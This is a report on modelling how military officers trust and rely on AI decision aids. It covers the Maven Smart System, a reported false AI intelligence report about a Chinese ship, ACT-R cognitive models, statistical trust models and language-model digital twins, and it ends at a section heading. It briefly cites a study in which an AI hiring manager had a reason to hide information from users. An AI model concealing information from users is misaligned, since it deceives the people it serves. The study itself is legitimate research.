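# Modelling how military officers work with AI decision aids, using cognitive architectures

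## Officers, AI decision aids and cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that embodies a theory of how people store and recall memories, take in what they see, choose an action and carry it out. Researchers use it to build models of particular tasks that roughly reproduce how long people take, how they forget and the mistakes they make. Over the past two decades, some researchers have used such models to study how people work with decision aids. These are software, now usually AI, that offers a recommendation, cue or assessment that a person may accept or reject. This report focuses on military officers, who have recently adopted AI decision aids in very large numbers.

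In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command produced a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The error came from an AI chatbot. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the episode public on 18 September in a CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

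Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, retells CNN's account. The analyst queried the chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined the underlying intelligence more closely and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not determine what the ship was actually carrying. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war".

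All of this comes from four anonymous people who spoke to one news organisation, CNN, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions. The outline is clear enough to work with, but it lacks the analyst's own reasons, which a psychologist would most want to know.

A simulation of that analyst would have to predict whether the analyst believed the chatbot, and what past experience with it led to that judgement. It would also have to predict how much attention the analyst had left for checking during a war, with other work waiting. Researchers call the share of a person's limited capacity that a task takes up its workload. Finally, the simulation would have to predict which errors get through. Officials caught this one, but late. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports, citing CNN's sources, that comparable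 errors had happened before.

The commanders are harder to model. They treated the report as accurate, and officials worked out only in the run-up to the operation that AI had produced its contents. As far as the commanders knew, they were trusting a document in a familiar format rather than an AI. A model of one person and one aid covers the analyst's role but leaves out the commanders'.

### What officers use now

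Some military decision aids pick out possible targets in images, some condense intelligence, and some draft courses of action, the alternative plans from which a commander chooses. The Maven Smart System, supplied by the US company Palantir, does most of this in one platform. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort that began about a decade ago. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the platform combines object detections from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply chain status. Al-Monitor (2026) recounts a demonstration in which a Pentagon official showed how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting workflow, assesses the available assets and presents a commander with options. Users can also question the system in ordinary language through a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT.

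Researchers have also studied aids that draft whole plans. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a prototype built at the Army Research Laboratory that gave a language model excerpts from military doctrine and had it generate courses of action from a commander's input. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), discusses uses away from the front line, including aids that would keep artillery and missile units supplied with ammunition or help with the joint air tasking cycle, in which planners assign aircraft to missions.

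The US military now uses AI decision aids on a new scale. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports remarks by two Pentagon officials at a conference in September. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, or about 340 a day. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, puts the figure for the first 24 hours at more than 1,000 targets, ten times what had been possible before.

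These figures do not show that checking was impossible, because the rate is for the whole force and does not show how long any one officer spent on any one target. In Harper's account, the officials did not say how many of Maven's suggestions were wrong or how many the officers rejected, and a modeller would need both numbers.

Maven's place in the US military looks settled for now. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, directed the department to make it a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has offered accounts to authorised personnel at every level of the commands its order covers. The Coast Guard is also pursuing the system, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The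 U.S. Army is bringing it into the schools that train officers for staff work and command, so that graduates know the software before they reach their units.

But the software they know may change. Maven's language functions used to run on Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic. After a dispute over the uses Anthropic would allow, the Pentagon moved them to other models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge, as saying that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok, from the company xAI, much faster. Even if he is right, an officer who had learned by experience where Claude went wrong now had partly to start again. Any model in which trust grows out of experience has to allow for the possibility that the experience was with a different system.

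### Trust and reliance

On 16 September, two days before the CNN story, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An officer can approve a recommendation because it looks right, because the last twenty were right, or because there is no time to do anything else, and the approval looks the same in each case. Researchers therefore distinguish between some terms that people often use interchangeably.

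Trust is a person's expectation of how well the aid will perform, and reliance is whether the person uses the aid and follows its advice. One official told Vincent that staff had been ordered not to bring in a product without running it through AI at least once. Staff under that rule use the aid however well or badly they expect it to perform. Someone else may think highly of an aid but not use it, because opening it takes longer than doing the job by hand. Recording key presses therefore measures reliance, while a questionnaire measures something closer to trust. The analyst in the ship incident plainly relied on the chatbot, but we can only guess whether the analyst trusted it, because an analyst in a hurry would have produced the same report.

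Calibration is the fit between trust or reliance and the aid's real reliability. An officer's overall rate of reliance can match the aid's reliability exactly, yet the officer and the aid together can do worse than the aid alone. Suppose that an aid labels 100 ships as suspicious or harmless and gets 80 right. An officer who expects it to be right about 80 times in 100 has well-calibrated trust. If the officer accepts 80 labels at random and overrules the other 20, about 64 of the accepted labels will be right, but only about 4 of the overruled labels will be wrong. The officer ends up right about 68 ships, when accepting every label would have given 80. To do better, the officer has to overrule the aid on the particular occasions when it is wrong, which takes independent evidence, such as a ship's manifest, and the time to read it.

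Misuse is relying on an aid more than its performance warrants, and disuse is relying on it less. Misuse in this sense doesn't imply bad intentions. The officer in the example does both, accepting about 16 wrong labels and overruling about 16 right ones. The ship incident is a case of misuse, but it doesn't show that officers mostly err in that direction. Disuse rarely makes the news, because dismissing a correct warning often doesn't lead to a near miss that people could report.

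An officer's trust in an aid can become miscalibrated for several reasons. CSET, in a report on AI decision support for commanders, warns that language models can present wrong information confidently and make up justifications, which makes people more willing to accept a bad recommendation. It also warns that aids are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data, and that organisations rely on them too heavily because they seem easy to use. More fundamentally, CSET notes that some questions, such as "What will the enemy do?", carry uncertainty that no software can remove, and that data about combat are scarce. For such questions, nobody knows the aid's true reliability, so there is no agreed figure for an officer's trust to match.

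CSET recommends training and examining operators, certifying units regularly and keeping records of errors. This advice is sensible, but it does not quantify how many correct alerts it takes before an officer stops checking, or how many errors a second task on the next screen adds. Predicting these effects requires a theory of the officer that yields times and error rates.

### A theory of the mind that runs on a computer

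Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI research, introduced the term "cognitive architecture" in 1971. In a 1990 book, he argued that psychologists should try to develop unified theories of cognition, each of them "a single system of mechanisms" behind everything from recalling a name to solving a problem. He thought that no one had such a theory yet but that they were within reach. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2019) quote him on this in *ACT-R* and leave open whether any existing architecture will turn out to be the right one.

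Their review is about ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought-Rational), which John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed. Most of the research on decision aids that uses a cognitive architecture uses ACT-R. It provides a fixed set of mechanisms but no knowledge of any job, so the modeller adds what a person doing the job would know.

Driving is the standard example. In 2006 Dario Salvucci wrote down what a driver knows (what other cars and lanes are, when and how to turn), put it into ACT-R and connected ACT-R's simulated eyes and hands to a car simulator. The model drove, and he could use it to predict when it would turn and stop. Later he added knowledge of how to dial a telephone. Salvucci could then predict how dialling affects driving, because both tasks use the same eyes, hands and memory. Much of the military work follows the same plan, with a radar picture in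 place of the road and an AI aid in place of the telephone.

The mechanisms come in modules, each of which handles one kind of information. A visual module identifies objects, a goal module tracks what the person is trying to do, a declarative module retrieves facts and past events from memory, and a manual module controls the hands. Other modules handle hearing and the sense of passing time.

Each module makes only a small part of what it is doing available to the rest of the system, through a holding place that Ritter and colleagues call a buffer. A buffer holds a chunk, which is a small set of labelled facts. A chunk for an old alert might record that the aid made it, that it concerned a fishing boat, and that it was wrong. The visual module has two buffers, one for where an object is and one for what it is, and the second stays empty until the model attends to that location.

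A central system compares the buffers with a stock of production rules, each of which has an "if" part and a "then" part. If the buffers match the "if" part, the "then" part may change a buffer or send a command to a module. When several rules match, ACT-R adds some random noise to each rule's utility, a number for how worthwhile the rule has been, and picks the rule with the highest result. This cycle repeats about every 50 milliseconds. The modules can work at the same time, so the eyes can move during a memory search, but only one rule can fire at a time, so two tasks that both need rules must take turns.

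Each chunk in ACT-R's memory has an activation value, which rises when the person uses the memory and determines whether and how quickly they can recall it. If the activation falls below a threshold, recall fails, and the model stops unless it has another way to continue. ACT-R began in 1973 as a simulation of memory alone, and Ritter and colleagues judge that memory is still what it models best. That strength would be useful for modelling trust in an aid if such trust comes largely from remembering how the aid performed before.

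### One alert, one key

In the simplest decision an officer could make with an aid, an alert reading "hostile vessel" appears on a screen, and the officer presses one key to accept it or another to reject it. A minimal model of this decision might need four rules.

| What the buffers hold | Rule that fires | What the module does next |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: watch the screen. Where: something new at upper left | Look at the new object | The visual module shifts attention and reads "hostile vessel" |
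| What: an alert, "hostile vessel" | Recall an earlier alert of this kind | The declarative module brings back a case in which the aid was right |
| Memory: earlier alert, aid right | Decide to accept | The goal module changes the goal to "accept" |
| Goal: accept. Hand: free | Press the accept key | The manual module moves the finger |

Four rules at 50 milliseconds each take 200 milliseconds. The whole decision takes longer because looking, remembering and pressing also take time, each usually more than a rule does. ACT-R calculates those times from equations fitted to human performance, and it prints a trace of every step with its predicted time. A modeller can compare that trace with records of people doing the same task on the same screen.

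The modeller could also give the simulated officer a rule for looking at the radar track before deciding. This rule matches at the same moment as the rule for recalling an earlier alert. Checking the track requires extra rules, at least one more eye movement and perhaps another memory search. If checking has seldom helped, the rule's utility will be low and the officer will usually skip it, but because of the noise in the utilities, the officer will sometimes check anyway.

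This small model represents trust, workload and error. Trust is held in the remembered cases and changes as new ones are added. Workload is the time during which the modules and rules are busy, and a second task would lengthen the queue. The model may accept a false alert because it retrieves a recent success more easily than an old failure, or because another rule was selected over the rule for checking. The rate at which it accepts false alerts comes from these mechanisms rather than from a figure set by the modeller, and an experiment can show that the rate is wrong.

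Some of the program's behaviour, though, reflects how the software works rather than human psychology. If rules send commands to the simulated fingers too quickly, the manual module can jam, and the model does nothing. A reader could mistake this for an officer freezing under pressure. Ritter and colleagues checked with Dan Bothell, who supplied technical corrections to their review, and he told them that the jamming is a software detail and not a claim about how people move.

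The theory also has gaps. Ritter and colleagues note that standard ACT-R has no emotions and mostly does not learn to recognise new visual symbols, and both matter to an officer in combat with an unfamiliar display. A bigger problem is that the task of the analyst with the manifest is much harder to model than this example. Pressing a key in answer to two words on a screen takes only a few rules, but judging whether a ship's papers suggest a nuclear program draws on years of training, which ACT-R does not supply. The modeller has to find out what analysts know and write it into the model, and how well this is done limits how good the predictions can be.

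ACT-R is related to other cognitive architectures, including Soar and EPIC. Soar, which Newell helped create, fires its rules in parallel and is used mostly to build larger AI systems. David Kieras and David Meyer developed EPIC, which provided the basic theory behind ACT-R's simulated eyes and hands.

Software engineers also speak of the "architecture" of an AI agent, by which they mean how the parts of a product fit together, such as a language model, a store of notes, some tools and a loop that decides what to do next. These agents are also said to have "memory" and "goals", so the two senses of "architecture" are easy to confuse. Ritter and colleagues put agent architectures in a separate class because these "focus on performance alone". Engineers will want to fix an agent that loses track of a warning after ten minutes, but a realistic model of an officer must sometimes lose track of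 one, because real officers do. In a simulation of the ship incident, the chatbot would be an agent in the engineers' sense, and the analyst would be a model in ACT-R.

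## Choosing the kind of model

An ACT-R model is one way to simulate the analyst in the ship incident. A statistician could instead fit an equation to records of which AI answers analysts accepted, and a software engineer could have a language model play the analyst and talk to the chatbot. Each kind of model requires different information to build and can be used to answer different questions.

*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) reviews the models of human behaviour that engineers might use to test future aircraft with a pilot on board. Descriptive models put into words how people behave and give no numbers. Formal models let engineers prove that a system stays safe in every situation the model covers. To predict how often an officer will accept bad advice, a modeller needs a computational model, which runs on a scenario and produces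 numbers.

Wang and Pinto call trust and workload "hidden states", meaning that nobody can observe them directly. Researchers still argue about how to define and measure them, but engineers find them useful. The choice between models depends largely on how the modeller wants to represent trust. In a statistical model, trust is a label that software infers from a person's past choices. In ACT-R, it consists largely of memories of how the aid has performed. In a human digital twin, a simulated person usually generated by a language model, it may be a line in a written profile.

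| Kind of model | What the modeller supplies | What it can predict | What it cannot predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model of reliance | Records of people accepting and rejecting advice | How often similar people will accept similar advice | How long a decision takes, how busy the person is, what a new display would change |
| Cognitive architecture | The knowledge and rules for one task, added to a fixed theory of the mind | Choices, times and errors, step by step | Anything that depends on knowledge the modeller left out, including most open conversation |
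| Human digital twin | A profile, a scenario and a language model | What a person might plausibly say or do | How long a step takes, or what a person would have forgotten by then |
| Hybrid of language model and architecture | Some of both | Depends on which part remembers and decides | Timing and forgetting, if the language model handles them |

### Statistical models of reliance

*Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li, Lu and Yin, 2023) uses a hidden Markov model. The model assumes that a person is always in one of a few hidden states, here levels of trust in the AI, and that the next state depends on the present one rather than on the whole history.

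The model consists of three sets of probabilities. The first gives the chance that a person starts in each state, based on the person's background and the first case. The second gives the chance of moving from one state to another, based on the current case and on how the last decision turned out. The third gives the chance that a person in a given state accepts the AI's advice on a given case. Software searches for the values that make the recorded choices most probable.

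The records came from 245 online workers in the US. Each read 20 short profiles, with details such as a person's age, occupation and working hours, and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Every profile came with an AI's prediction, which was right for 15 of the 20. The workers learned immediately whether each answer was correct. They earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group.

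The model fitted the data best with three trust states. To test it, Li and colleagues fitted it to data from four-fifths of the workers and predicted the choices of the rest, repeating this until they had predicted everyone's. It predicted individual choices better than any other model they tried, including standard machine-learning methods and a model in which people weigh the expected gains and losses of accepting the advice. A model with a fixed formula for trust sometimes did as well at predicting how many workers accepted the advice on each case.

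In the fitted model, workers in the high-trust state who had just accepted advice were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay in that state if the advice was right than if it was wrong. With the heavier penalty, the chance of staying in the same state rose by 2 to 4 percentage points. This effect is small, but the stake was also very small. Forty points were worth ten cents, so the heavier penalty came to five cents.

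Li and colleagues regard trust as an emotion, but their experiment did not measure emotion. They labelled the states low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted the advice, without asking the workers how much they trusted the AI. The model's good fit shows that assuming a hidden state helps, which would be equally true if the state were a habit or an expectation. Because trust in this model is a summary of reliance, the model cannot represent an officer who distrusts an aid but uses it because of an order.

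Another problem with the data is that a worker who saw the AI's prediction and gave the same answer counts as having accepted it, even if the worker would have given that answer anyway. An experimenter can avoid this by asking for people's own answers first, but people at work rarely record their own answer before seeing the AI's. *AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to estimate reliance without those initial answers.

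Their participants sometimes worked with an AI and sometimes without. From the answers given without it, the model estimates each person's ability, *a*, and each problem's difficulty, *d*. It then calculates the probability, θ, that this person would solve this problem alone:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = *s* × *a* − *d*

Here *s* is a number for how sharply the problem separates able people from less able ones. The model next assumes that people who disagree with the AI switch to its answer with probability α. When the AI is right, a person can end up right in two ways, by knowing the answer or by switching to it:

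probability of a right answer = θ + (1 − θ) × α

Suppose an officer can correctly identify 60 out of 100 vessels alone, and 80 when an aid shows the right answer. Then α is 0.5, because the aid changed the officer's mind in half of the 40 cases where they would have been wrong. A log of the officer's decisions would contain 80 acceptances, but only 20 of them came from relying on the aid.

Tejeda and colleagues let α vary with how confident the person was, how confident the AI was and which of three AIs the person worked with. One AI was less accurate than people on average, one about as accurate and one more accurate. In the main experiment, 60 online workers sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as boats and bears, with the AI's suggestions beside them. Another 75 workers answered before seeing the suggestions, so the researchers could count directly how often they switched.

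Like the counted rates, the inferred rates showed that people switched more often when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and that they switched more often to the better AIs. When the researchers held back some of the answers, the model's predictions of them reproduced all the trends but somewhat underestimated how much the AI helped. This was an easier test than the one Li and colleagues set, because the model had already been fitted to other answers from the same people.

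The workers in this experiment relied on the AI sensibly. Their way of combining its answers with their own scored in or near the top 10% of possible ways. Tejeda and colleagues offer two explanations. Nearly everyone is an expert at recognising everyday objects, so the workers could tell when they were unsure, and they saw the correct answer after every photograph. Neither explanation applies to most intelligence work. An analyst may wait weeks to learn whether a report was right, or never find out. Li and colleagues likewise warn that their model may not carry over to tasks that lack immediate feedback or need specialist knowledge.

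A military organisation could still use both methods. Logs from a system like Maven could show when officers accepted the aid's advice, and the organisation could use the Tejeda model to avoid mistaking agreement with the aid for reliance on it. The model would need a sample of cases that officers had judged without the aid, which may be hard to get where staff have orders to run everything through AI.

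Neither model performs the task, however. Each takes a few numbers that describe the case and returns a probability. Neither represents the screen or the passage of time, so they cannot predict how long a decision takes or how much attention the officer has left. If a commander gives the officer another radar picture to watch, both models will still predict the same acceptance rate until someone collects new data. A few mathematical models include time, such as Extended Decision Field Theory, in which a preference for relying on the aid builds up and fades.

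### Models that perform the task

A model in a cognitive architecture operates the screen, so it responds when the screen changes. If a designer moves the aid's confidence score to another page, one click away, a statistical model fitted to the old screen has no input for this change. In ACT-R, opening the other page takes time, and the simulated officer will usually skip this step if it has seldom helped, as with the radar track in the earlier example. The modeller can therefore predict the effect of the new screen before anyone builds it.

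These predictions come from limits on memory, attention and movement that the architecture imposes on every task. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) uses ACT-R to study how people cooperate with an AI in a task called PigChase. It describes the ability to account for human limitations as the distinctive feature of cognitive models.

In return, the modeller has to supply far more. Wang and Pinto note that such models rest on both general theories of cognition and assumptions about the particular field, such as how helicopter pilots train. To model a radar officer, the modeller has to decide what the officer knows, which rules compete, how useful each rule seems at the start and how much noise to add. Any of these choices may be to blame if the predictions fail, and the predictions may succeed because the modeller adjusted the choices to fit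 the data. The best protection is to take as many values as possible from earlier studies and to fix the rest before looking at the new data.

The work can take months, and few people know how to do it. Ganeriwala, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* that complex coding has slowed the adoption of ACT-R and Soar. They tested whether ChatGPT could help by translating a model between the two. Although the model only counted, they report initial syntax error rates of 67% in one direction and 72% in the other, and the 12 translations needed between two and three rounds of correction on average.

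Those figures probably overstate the difficulty now, because the researchers used ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o, which newer models have long since surpassed. But experts also had to check that each translation kept the logic of the task. That check will still be needed when language models write better code, because a program can run without errors and still describe something no officer does.

Modellers can answer some questions without a cognitive architecture. Task-network tools can estimate workload by adding up the demands of a chain of timed steps, without simulating the thinking behind each step.

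### Language models that play people

The analyst in the ship incident worked with the chatbot in ordinary language rather than by pressing one of two keys. The main attraction of human digital twins is that a language model can imitate this kind of exchange with very little preparation.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, wanted its *EMHAT* programme (Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams) to create simulated people who would work with AI systems on tasks that mimic military operations. Researchers were to assess how often these teams completed their tasks compared with a baseline, and how the AI adapted to what the simulated people did.

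Part of the work went to Aptima, a company in Massachusetts. In *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams*, Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had language models simulate a team's conversation during a mission from an earlier DARPA programme. They tried five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, with three versions of the prompt, and ran each 20 times for 100 turns. The shortest prompt described the mission and each member's role. A longer one added chat logs from a real team that had done well, and the longest also included the outcome of that team's mission. They then compared the simulated conversations with the real one.

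All five models were too positive. In one run, the simulated team members running on Llama tried to write the whole simulation in a single reply. GPT-4o-mini came closest to the human team's tone when given the longer prompts, but this is weak evidence that it resembles a human team. Those prompts included logs from the same mission used for the comparison, so the model could score well by imitating the logs. The comparison also used only one human team, which gives little idea of how much human teams vary.

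These runs could not reveal any trust behaviour. The simulated teams only talked, and the researchers did not track progress on the mission, so following bad advice had no consequences for a twin. Nguyen and colleagues analysed trust only in data from human teams, where signs of joy were associated with more trust in the AI's recommendations and signs of sadness with less. They had planned but not yet run a trust experiment on twins, which would vary the twins' openness, agreeableness and general readiness to trust AI, along with the AI's competence and the fullness of its explanations.

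Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that twins can copy observable behaviour but not the emotions, bodily reactions and perception that drive it. They add that many twins represent time only as the order of events. The simulation can show that such a twin checked the manifest before approving the report, but not whether the check took ten seconds or ten minutes.

Later work did simulate trust. FAIS Lab's *VirT-Lab Project* (2025), a progress report on another part of the DARPA programme, describes about 700 simulated rescue missions, each with two twins and one AI agent. The AI's reliability and the twins' propensity to trust were critical to how the teams worked and whether they succeeded. The report mentions no comparison with human teams, and without one the finding about propensity to trust is hard to interpret. Experimenters give a twin this trait by describing it in words, so the result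 may show only that the language model followed its description.

Aptima's next study does include human data, though the simulated teams had no AI decision aid. In *Compound AI for Decision Advantage*, Volkova, Cassani and colleagues (2025) ran 64 simulated rescue missions in which a medic, an engineer and a transporter worked together. They varied the members' ability and their commitment to the team, and compared the wording of the twins' messages with that of messages from people in the same roles. The transporters' messages overlapped most with the human ones, while the engineers' hardly overlapped at all.

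Volkova and colleagues nevertheless call their framework "immediately applicable" and say that commanders could use it to choose teams. They recommend, for example, pairing engineers, who made the simulated teams more fearful, with transporters, who made them calmer. That advice depends on how the twins behaved as engineers, the role in which they sounded least like people. An officer should not choose a team on this basis until someone has seen the same effect in human teams.

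The most informative comparison comes from outside military work. In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 2,000 simulated conversations and then put 290 real people in the same situations. In some, a job candidate negotiated with an AI hiring manager, and in others the AI had a reason to hide something from the user. The simulations suggested that users' personalities strongly influenced the outcome. Among real people, the AI's attributes mattered much more, above all whether it showed some of its reasoning.

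Part of this gap may exist because the human study included so few disagreeable people that it could easily have missed an effect of agreeableness. Of its 290 participants, 265 scored high on the trait, whereas the simulated users were split evenly between high and low. But this does not explain why the simulated users reacted less to the AI's openness. That failure is more serious for someone designing a decision aid, because a designer who relied on the simulations might have sorted officers by personality without changing the display.

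Other comparisons had similar results. Cohen and colleagues cite a replication of 156 psychological experiments in which language models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, but with effect sizes two to three times larger than in people. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) compared digital twins with a human sample on a questionnaire about distrust of the health care system. The twins showed some potential to reproduce population-wide trends but had trouble with finer distinctions between subgroups. Serving officers are a small subgroup, and much of what they know is not public, so there is little reason to expect a language model to simulate them better than it simulates patients.

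The case for twins is that they can simulate a wide range of situations and take little work to set up and change. With a system such as *VirtLab* (2025), a researcher can fill in a web page with a scenario and each member's personality, skills and role, watch the mission, and then interview the simulated members about their reasoning. The researcher can turn a cautious analyst into a reckless one by editing a sentence. Researchers can also simulate situations they could not ethically create, such as a team with a traitor in it.

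A language model contains no fixed theory of how people forget or how long they take, which counts against using one to simulate a person. It can write that it is tired and then recall every word of a report from three hours earlier. Its errors may also differ from a person's. Cohen and colleagues used GPT-4o to play both the simulated user and the AI. If the same model plays both the analyst and the chatbot, we would learn little about the human analyst, because the simulated one may miss a mistake when both share the same blind spot, or may notice it instantly because a language model reads a manifest in moments.

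### Joining a language model to an architecture

A hybrid is meant to keep the language model's range while adding some of the structure it lacks. *COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, November 2026), from Stanford and Microsoft, describes a hybrid for simulating people who use desktop software. Its design, partly inspired by ACT-R, divides the work among modules that pick out what the simulated user notices on the screen, retrieve knowledge, interpret the situation, update states such as frustration, choose an action and carry it out. Language models handle much of the processing within the modules, but each module receives only certain information from the others, so a researcher can change one thing and trace the effects.

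In one demonstration, a simulated user failed to open a report. When the researchers set its initial frustration low, it tried again and succeeded, but when they set it high, it decided to ask for help. They ran each setting only once, and the result shows that the setting can change the simulated user's behaviour but doesn't show that people behave this way.

Chi and colleagues also tested COGENT against human records. It predicted 59.8% of 1,208 recorded actions exactly, compared with 53.7% for a simpler simulated user, which was the same language model with only an instruction to behave like a user. On 43 other tasks, which the simulated users carried out themselves, COGENT's sequences of actions were also closer to people's. Some of that advantage came from extra computing. When the simpler user made five proposals at each step and took a majority vote, its sequences were no longer significantly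 worse than COGENT's, although COGENT still matched the overall mix of human actions better. On average, COGENT's sequences differed from a person's about twice as much as two people's sequences differed from each other.

The results on internal states bear more directly on officers. Chi and colleagues compared effort, frustration, time pressure and other states in a single COGENT run with reports from 42 people. COGENT largely reproduced which states tend to rise and fall together (rank correlation 0.86), but not how strongly. It reproduced the links between states and behaviour less well. People who felt more time pressure switched less between mouse and keyboard, while the estimated relationship in COGENT was in the opposite direction and not statistically significant. The simulated user had states that resembled workload, but there was no good evidence that they affected its behaviour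 as workload affects people's.

Memory is also a problem, because a researcher can empty COGENT's memory but cannot remove what the language model learned in training. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that this learning influences how the model interprets the screen. This makes it hard to simulate an officer who has never seen a particular display or heard of a particular weapon. When a study needs to predict recall or movement precisely, they suggest replacing the language model in some modules with specialised models of those processes. That would bring the design closer to ACT-R.

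*NL2CA* (2025) uses the language model earlier in the process. People describe in ordinary words how they make decisions, and the language model turns their descriptions into production rules for a cognitive architecture. The paper tests this in driving simulations. It also warns that cognitive models built by language models without human knowledge and data may not match people's behaviour well.

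For work with officers, this arrangement looks more promising than COGENT's. The modeller could interview analysts, have a language model draft the rules and ask an experienced analyst to correct them. If the rules ran in ACT-R, the model's timing and forgetting would come from a theory that experiments can test. The interview is the weak point, because experts often cannot describe what they do, and a language model may fill the gaps with rules that only sound sensible.

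### Which question calls for which model

The choice depends mainly on how the situation to be predicted differs from the one in the modeller's data. If the officers, the aid and the working conditions will stay much the same, a statistical model is easy to build and probably accurate enough. If the display, the pace or the number of simultaneous tasks will change, the modeller needs a cognitive architecture, which performs the task under human limits. A digital twin is useful when nobody yet knows what people might say or do. It can suggest hypotheses and expose flaws in an experiment before it is run, but its answers should not replace those of human participants. A hybrid makes sense when the work consists largely of reading and writing and its timing also matters, provided that the architecture handles memory and timing rather than the language model.

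After the ship incident, Special Operations Command might want to know how often its analysts pass on AI-written findings that they would not have reached alone. The Tejeda model could estimate that from logs and a sample of cases done without AI. If the command planned to make analysts open the original intelligence before sending a report, an ACT-R model could predict how much time this would take and whether busy analysts would skip it. To learn how analysts might question a chatbot that sounds certain, the command could start with a few hundred simulated conversations and then watch some analysts question one.

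## Turning an officer's job into a task the model can perform

Before an ACT-R model can predict whether a busy analyst will open the original intelligence, researchers have to find out what analysts decide, look at and already know, and what interrupts them. They call this cognitive task analysis. Kieras and Santoro, in *Computational GOMS Modeling of a Complex Team Task* (2004), warn that a model "can be wildly inaccurate if the task analysis is wrong", even when the general method behind it is sound.

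### Describing the work

*Cognitive Task Analysis and Modeling of Decision Making in Complex Environments*, a 1998 chapter by Zachary, Ryder and Hicinbothom, describes the job of a US Navy anti-air warfare coordinator. This officer sits at a radar display, works out which aircraft threaten the ship and coordinates the response. Recording at sea was impractical, so the researchers filmed officers during parts of four three-week classes at a training simulator on shore, which had the same workstations as the ships. Asking the officers to explain their decisions mid-battle would have disrupted their work, and they had to return to duty afterwards. A second group of experts therefore watched each recording once in silence and explained the officer's decisions during a second viewing.

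These explanations are informed guesses about someone else's thinking. An expert can say why an officer should have warned an aircraft at a certain moment, but the officer on the recording may have acted for another reason.

A modeller can start with the officer's decisions. Zachary and colleagues identified ten tasks, such as evaluating an aircraft, planning a response to it and engaging it. Each task has a trigger and a priority, so a new threat can interrupt whatever the officer is doing. They also listed 19 kinds of cue that inform the officer, including new symbols on the display and reports from teammates over the headset. They sorted the officer's picture of the situation into six panels. On the threat panel, an aircraft starts as unknown, moves up a level if the officer needs to watch it, and moves up again if it calls for action such as a warning. It becomes a possible target once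 it meets the rules of engagement. If it turns out to be an airliner, it drops off the panel.

After reading an aircraft's data, the officer estimates how much time is left. If there isn't enough, the officer skips assessing the aircraft's intentions and checking whether it belongs to a group.

The seriousness of each kind of error is harder to determine. A modeller who uses ACT-R's reward learning has to assign one number to shooting down an airliner and another to letting a missile through. No recording contains those numbers, and officers may be unable or unwilling to state them.

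Zachary and colleagues wrote their description for their own framework, COGNET. In ACT-R, its parts might look like this:

| Part of the description | Example from air defence | Form in ACT-R |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Warn an approaching aircraft or keep watching it | Production rules that compete |
| Information on the screen | The aircraft's position, speed and identity label | Objects that the visual module can find and read |
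| Knowledge | Airliners usually keep to known corridors | Chunks in memory, or conditions in the rules |
| Time limit | The aircraft will soon be within range | Events that happen on the display whether or not the model is ready |
| Cost of an error | The ship fires on an airliner | A penalty that lowers the utility of the rules that led to it |

The modeller also has to decide how finely to divide the work. Gray, Kirschenbaum and Ehret (1997), in *The Precis of Project Nemo, Phase 1*, studied six experienced submarine officers as they tried to locate an enemy submarine in a simulated ocean. Nine basic operations, such as asking for a piece of information, were enough to describe what the officers said and did. The officers used about four operations to reach each small goal, then reassessed the situation and chose the next goal. They did not follow a long plan, so a model of their work needs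 a fairly small set of operations but a great deal of knowledge to choose between them.

*The Précis of Project Nemo, Phase 2* (Kirschenbaum and Gray, 2000) reports tests of 36 active-duty officers at two submarine bases, using a simpler simulation than in the previous phase. The program covered each item of data with a black box until the officer clicked on it, so it could record what each officer looked at and for how long. One officer, for example, uncovered a bearing for 1.15 seconds. Detailed coding of 18 officers' sessions yielded 9,073 operations, which a modeller could compare with the trace from an ACT-R model. Clicking takes longer than glancing, so officers may have checked less than they would on an ordinary display.

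### Making the description run

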